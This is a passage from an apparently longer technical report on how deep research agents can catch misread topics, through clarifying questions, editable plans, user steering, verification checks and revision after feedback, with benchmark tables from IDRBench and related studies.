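When a title has several real meanings, only the user can say which one is right. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deep research agents gain from asking questions, though the questions were not about mistaken topics. It used 100 research requests, half in English and half in Chinese, each paired with a finished report. A model shortened each request by 10 to 90 percent but kept its topic. For example, in a request for study notes on the Diamond Sutra, the model replaced a list of areas such as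 marriage, parenting and business with "various aspects of life".

Seven models then worked on every shortened request twice, once alone and once with the option of asking questions. They could ask up to two questions at a time, once during planning, three times during the research and once before writing. GPT-5.1 played the user, with the paired report in its prompt and instructions to guide the agent toward a similar one. Feng's team scored the results on five measures of similarity to the paired report and averaged the scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

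| Model | Score alone | Score with questions | Rounds of questions | API cost alone | API cost with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.59 | 78.97 | 1.32 | $0.473 | $0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.45 | 79.89 | 3.41 | $0.393 | $0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.51 | 80.47 | 1.93 | $0.987 | $2.220 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.55 | 75.52 | 1.08 | $0.192 | $0.275 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.81 | 65.78 | 4.62 | $0.021 | $0.026 |
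| Qwen3-235B | 63.96 | 69.67 | 3.10 | $0.139 | $0.133 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.35 | 78.64 | 2.70 | $0.146 | $0.185 |

All seven models improved, by an average of 6.39 points. Asking more questions didn't reliably produce a larger gain, since Grok gained 8 points from about one round of questions and Gemini gained 6.4 from more than three. The score rose in 74.4 percent of individual cases and fell in 19.9 percent. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each comparison is between two single runs, and research agents rarely produce the same report twice.

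The gains may also be larger than they would be with real users, because the simulated user knew the report that the scoring rewarded. In a check with Gemini 2.5 Pro, two people answered the agent's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.25 to 76.76, compared with 78.42 for the simulated user. People's answers produced about three quarters of the simulated user's gain, although ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

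On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues let two models ask questions at only one stage. Both models gained the most from asking early, during planning, even though that stage allowed only one round of questions. Llama gained 8.8 points from asking only during planning, compared with 9.7 from asking at every stage. Gemini gained 2.1, compared with 4.7.

The models in IDRBench also asked questions far more readily than models in other studies. During planning, they asked in 72 to 100 percent of tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 asked in at most 18 percent of cases when Wen's team removed details from the requests. The models and tasks differ, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. In IDRBench, a separate agent decides whether to ask, and its planning prompt includes the question of whether any key terms need clarification. A developer could add such an agent to a writing pipeline fairly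 easily.

Because the shortened requests kept their topics, the experiment mainly tested missing preferences about scope and emphasis. Still, some questions about emphasis would expose a misread topic. If an agent asks whether the article on *Vultures 1* should focus on ecology or conservation, a user who wanted an article about an album will notice the mistake immediately, though a question about length would not reveal it. Asking about the meaning directly is safer, for example "Do you mean the 2024 album by ¥$?", but the agent can only ask this if it knows about the album, which may require a search.

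Asking also takes the user's time. Suppose a question costs the user *c* minutes, a misread article wastes *L* minutes, and *p* is the probability of a misreading. If the question always exposes the misreading, it saves time on average when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If the question takes half a minute and a wasted run takes ten minutes, asking saves time only when *p*, the chance of a misreading, exceeds 5 percent. A pipeline that misreads 1 topic in 20 would therefore break even by asking before every article. If it searches first and asks only when it finds several plausible meanings, *p* will be higher in the cases where it asks. The threshold is lower if the user might publish the wrong article or spend an hour reading it.

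Some pipelines, like the agents in the LifeSearch test, have nobody to answer their questions. Such a pipeline could choose the most probable meaning of the task and state it in the first line of the article. This wouldn't prevent a misreading, but it would let the reader notice one within seconds.

### Plans for approval

Two of the best-known deep research products let the user correct the agent's reading before the research starts. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that the user can edit. The user can then follow the progress and interrupt to change the focus. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Gemini also writes a plan that the user can edit before starting the research.

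A plan is easier to read than a report, and anyone who wanted an album would notice that a plan to research the feeding habits of vultures was wrong. But a vague plan, such as "Find background information, then examine public reactions", can fit either an album or an endangered bird. A plan also doesn't help a user who approves it without reading it, and neither company gives figures on these pages for how often users correct one.

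Developers who build their own writing pipelines don't get these steps automatically. OpenAI's developer guide *deep research* explains that in ChatGPT an intermediate model asks the questions and rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt for the research model. The version for developers has neither step and "simply starts researching based on the input it receives". Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes an agent that also starts at once unless the developer switches on "collaborative planning", which makes it return a plan, revise it on request and wait for approval.

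OpenAI also suggests that developers who add the rewriting step themselves instruct the model to keep every detail the user gave and leave missing details open instead of inventing them. That should prevent some invented restrictions, such as a budget the user never mentioned. It may not help with *Vultures 1*, because a model that confidently interprets the title as referring to birds is unlikely to treat the title's meaning as a missing detail. Rewriting also adds another handoff where the original request can get lost.

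### Steering the agents as they work

The year before RAPID came out, *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Co-STORM, a system from STORM's developers that lets the user correct the agents during the research. Several simulated experts and a moderator discuss a topic while the user watches. Co-STORM searches for background on the topic before it chooses the experts, so it has web pages to work from at the point where STORM probably went wrong.

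In Co-STORM, the user can join the discussion at any turn. The system then searches the web with the user's message and chooses new experts based on the results. A user who sees an ornithologist discussing *Vultures 1* could write "I mean the album by ¥$", and the next experts might be a music critic and a producer.

However, the pages about birds might still affect the final report. Co-STORM stores what it finds in a "mind map", a tree of concepts that later serves as the report's outline. Jiang and colleagues describe how the system adds and rearranges material and deletes concepts with no information attached, but they don't mention removing material on a subject the user has rejected.

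The moderator might detect the mistake even if the user says nothing. After two consecutive answers from experts, it asks a question based on pages that the searches returned but nobody cited. It ranks them by

score = cos(*i*, *t*)^*α* × (1 − cos(*i*, *q*))^(1 − *α*)

Here *i* is the page, *t* is the topic, *q* is the question that led to the page, and cos is the similarity between their embeddings. Jiang's team set *α* to 0.5. A page scores highly if it is close to the topic but far from the question.

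Suppose a search about what vultures eat also returns a review of the album. If the review has a similarity of 0.8 to the title and 0.3 to the question (all similarities here are invented), it scores √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75. An uncited page about the birds' diet, with similarities of 0.6 to the title and 0.8 to the question, scores √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35. The moderator would probably ask about the album, whereas STORM's expert would ignore the review because it doesn't answer the question. However, Jiang's team designed the moderator to prevent repetition, not misreadings, and the moderator can help only if a search returns a page about the album.

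Removing the moderator lowered the automatic relevance score from 3.78 to 3.56 out of 5. With a moderator but only one expert, the score was 3.73. This suggests that the moderator helps keep a report relevant, but the agents had presumably understood most of the topics, so the result may not show that a moderator can catch a misreading.

Twenty volunteers also tried Co-STORM. Seventy percent of those who compared it with a search engine preferred Co-STORM, as did 78 percent of those who compared it with a chatbot with web search. They rated Co-STORM only slightly higher for relevance, and the differences were not statistically significant. The study didn't record whether anyone corrected a misreading.

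Steering takes more of the user's attention than approving a plan, because a wrong turn can come at any point in the discussion. Steering also depends on what the user already knows. A user who was told to write about LK-99 but doesn't know what it is might accept a discussion of robotic arms.

### Checking the reading against the request

If no one is monitoring the pipeline, it must detect the misreading on its own. An ordinary fact-checker won't catch it, because it checks claims against their sources, not against the request.

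A verification gate can check the pipeline's interpretation of the request only if it has that interpretation in writing, along with the request, the outline and the sources. RAPID writes its interpretation down in its short introduction, but STORM has no equivalent. The table shows what different comparisons would reveal if every agent had mistaken *Vultures 1* for a bird.

| Comparison | Result for *Vultures 1* | What it can catch in other cases |
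|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and outline | They agree | An outline that strays from a correct interpretation |
| Interpretation and sources | They agree | Searches that returned pages on another subject |
| Outline and sources | They agree | Sections with no suitable material |
| Request and interpretation | They conflict if the request includes "(album)" | A condition that an agent dropped or changed |
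| Interpretation and a new search for the exact title | They probably conflict | A familiar meaning that the checking model would also have assumed |

The outline and the sources come from the interpretation, so comparing the three can't expose an error they share. The last two comparisons are more useful because they bring in something the misreading hasn't affected. If the request is only the title, the new search is especially important, since a checking model could easily make the same assumption about vultures as the agent it is checking. Singh and Pawar saw a similar problem in their numerical gates, which used the same program each time and mostly missed the same errors.

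For longer requests, the gate could use Hao and colleagues' method for scoring answers, which splits the request into conditions and judges each one separately. A request for "an article on the metal mercury, for children, with a section on safety" contains at least three conditions. *Vultures 1* on its own contains only one condition, which is ambiguous.

The check should probably be a separate model call with no other task. Adding it to a drafting agent's prompt may not be enough, because agents in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied often had contradicting evidence in their input and never mentioned it.

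Even a fairly accurate check can produce many false alarms, because misreadings seem to be uncommon. Suppose a pipeline misreads 5 percent of topics, and the check catches 80 percent of the misreadings but also flags 5 percent of the articles on the right subject. In 1,000 articles, the check correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags about 48. If the pipeline misreads only 1 percent of topics, the check correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 50, so about 1 flag in 7 is correct.

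These rates are invented, but they suggest that a pipeline shouldn't restart the research as soon as a possible misreading is flagged. Asking the user a question or running one more search would take much less work. If the misreading is confirmed, a message history like the one Xie and colleagues tested could show which stage to rerun.

The check can miss a misreading when the request is ambiguous. If the user types "Mercury" and means the god, an interpretation about the planet still fits the request, and a new search will probably support it. The check also can't detect a preference the user never stated.

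### Revising after feedback

Once a check or a person finds a problem, the agent still has to fix it. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents revise their reports. They ran three models on 50 research tasks in an open-source pipeline with a planner, a supervisor, researchers and a reporter. Another model scored each report against criteria that experts had written for the task.

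In one version of the test, the agent had to review and improve its own report with no outside information. In the other, it received feedback on gaps in its research, such as relying on summaries instead of original documents. GPT-4.1 wrote this feedback after seeing which criteria the report had met. In both versions, the agent then repeated the whole process, so the feedback came only between complete runs.

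| Model | First report | After self-review | After one round of feedback | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.76 | 40.18 | 53.11 | 54.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.77 | 44.86 | 56.19 | 51.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.20 | 56.66 | 65.35 | 69.36 |

Self-review barely improved the reports, even though the agents did more research than before. GPT-4.1 met only 13 more criteria overall, out of almost 2,000, compared with 208 more after one round of feedback. The agents could evidently improve their reports, but only when told what was missing. A pipeline whose last agent only rereads the article may have the same weakness.

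The feedback depended on the experts' criteria, which a pipeline wouldn't have for a new request, so the gains are probably closer to what a knowledgeable human reviewer could achieve than to what an automatic check would. Sabharwal and colleagues also didn't test misread topics. A report about the wrong subject might be easier to notice than a missing detail, as long as the request makes the subject clear.

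The second round was less successful because the agents lost material they had got right. GPT-4.1 failed 23.6 percent of the criteria its previous report had met. It effectively started again each time, and only 27 percent of the pages it had cited reappeared in the next report. DeepSeek kept 54 percent of its cited pages and failed only 9 percent of the criteria it had met.

For a misread topic, the advantage might be reversed. An article about birds contains almost nothing useful for an article about an album, so losing the old text does no harm. A model that builds on its previous report, as DeepSeek seems to do, might keep some of the material about birds. The pipeline in this experiment gave the agent its old report along with the feedback. After a misreading, leaving out the old report and starting again from a corrected request would probably be safer, since Laban and colleagues found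 that models did worse when their earlier answers were still in the conversation.

Starting again takes about as much work as the first run, and it works only if the agent can find the right sources. In one of Sabharwal's tasks, on the finances of the exchange company CME Group, GPT-4.1 received feedback to use quarterly filings instead of annual totals. In its revision, it reported that a key quarterly figure was unavailable and made errors in some figures that had been correct. Its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.
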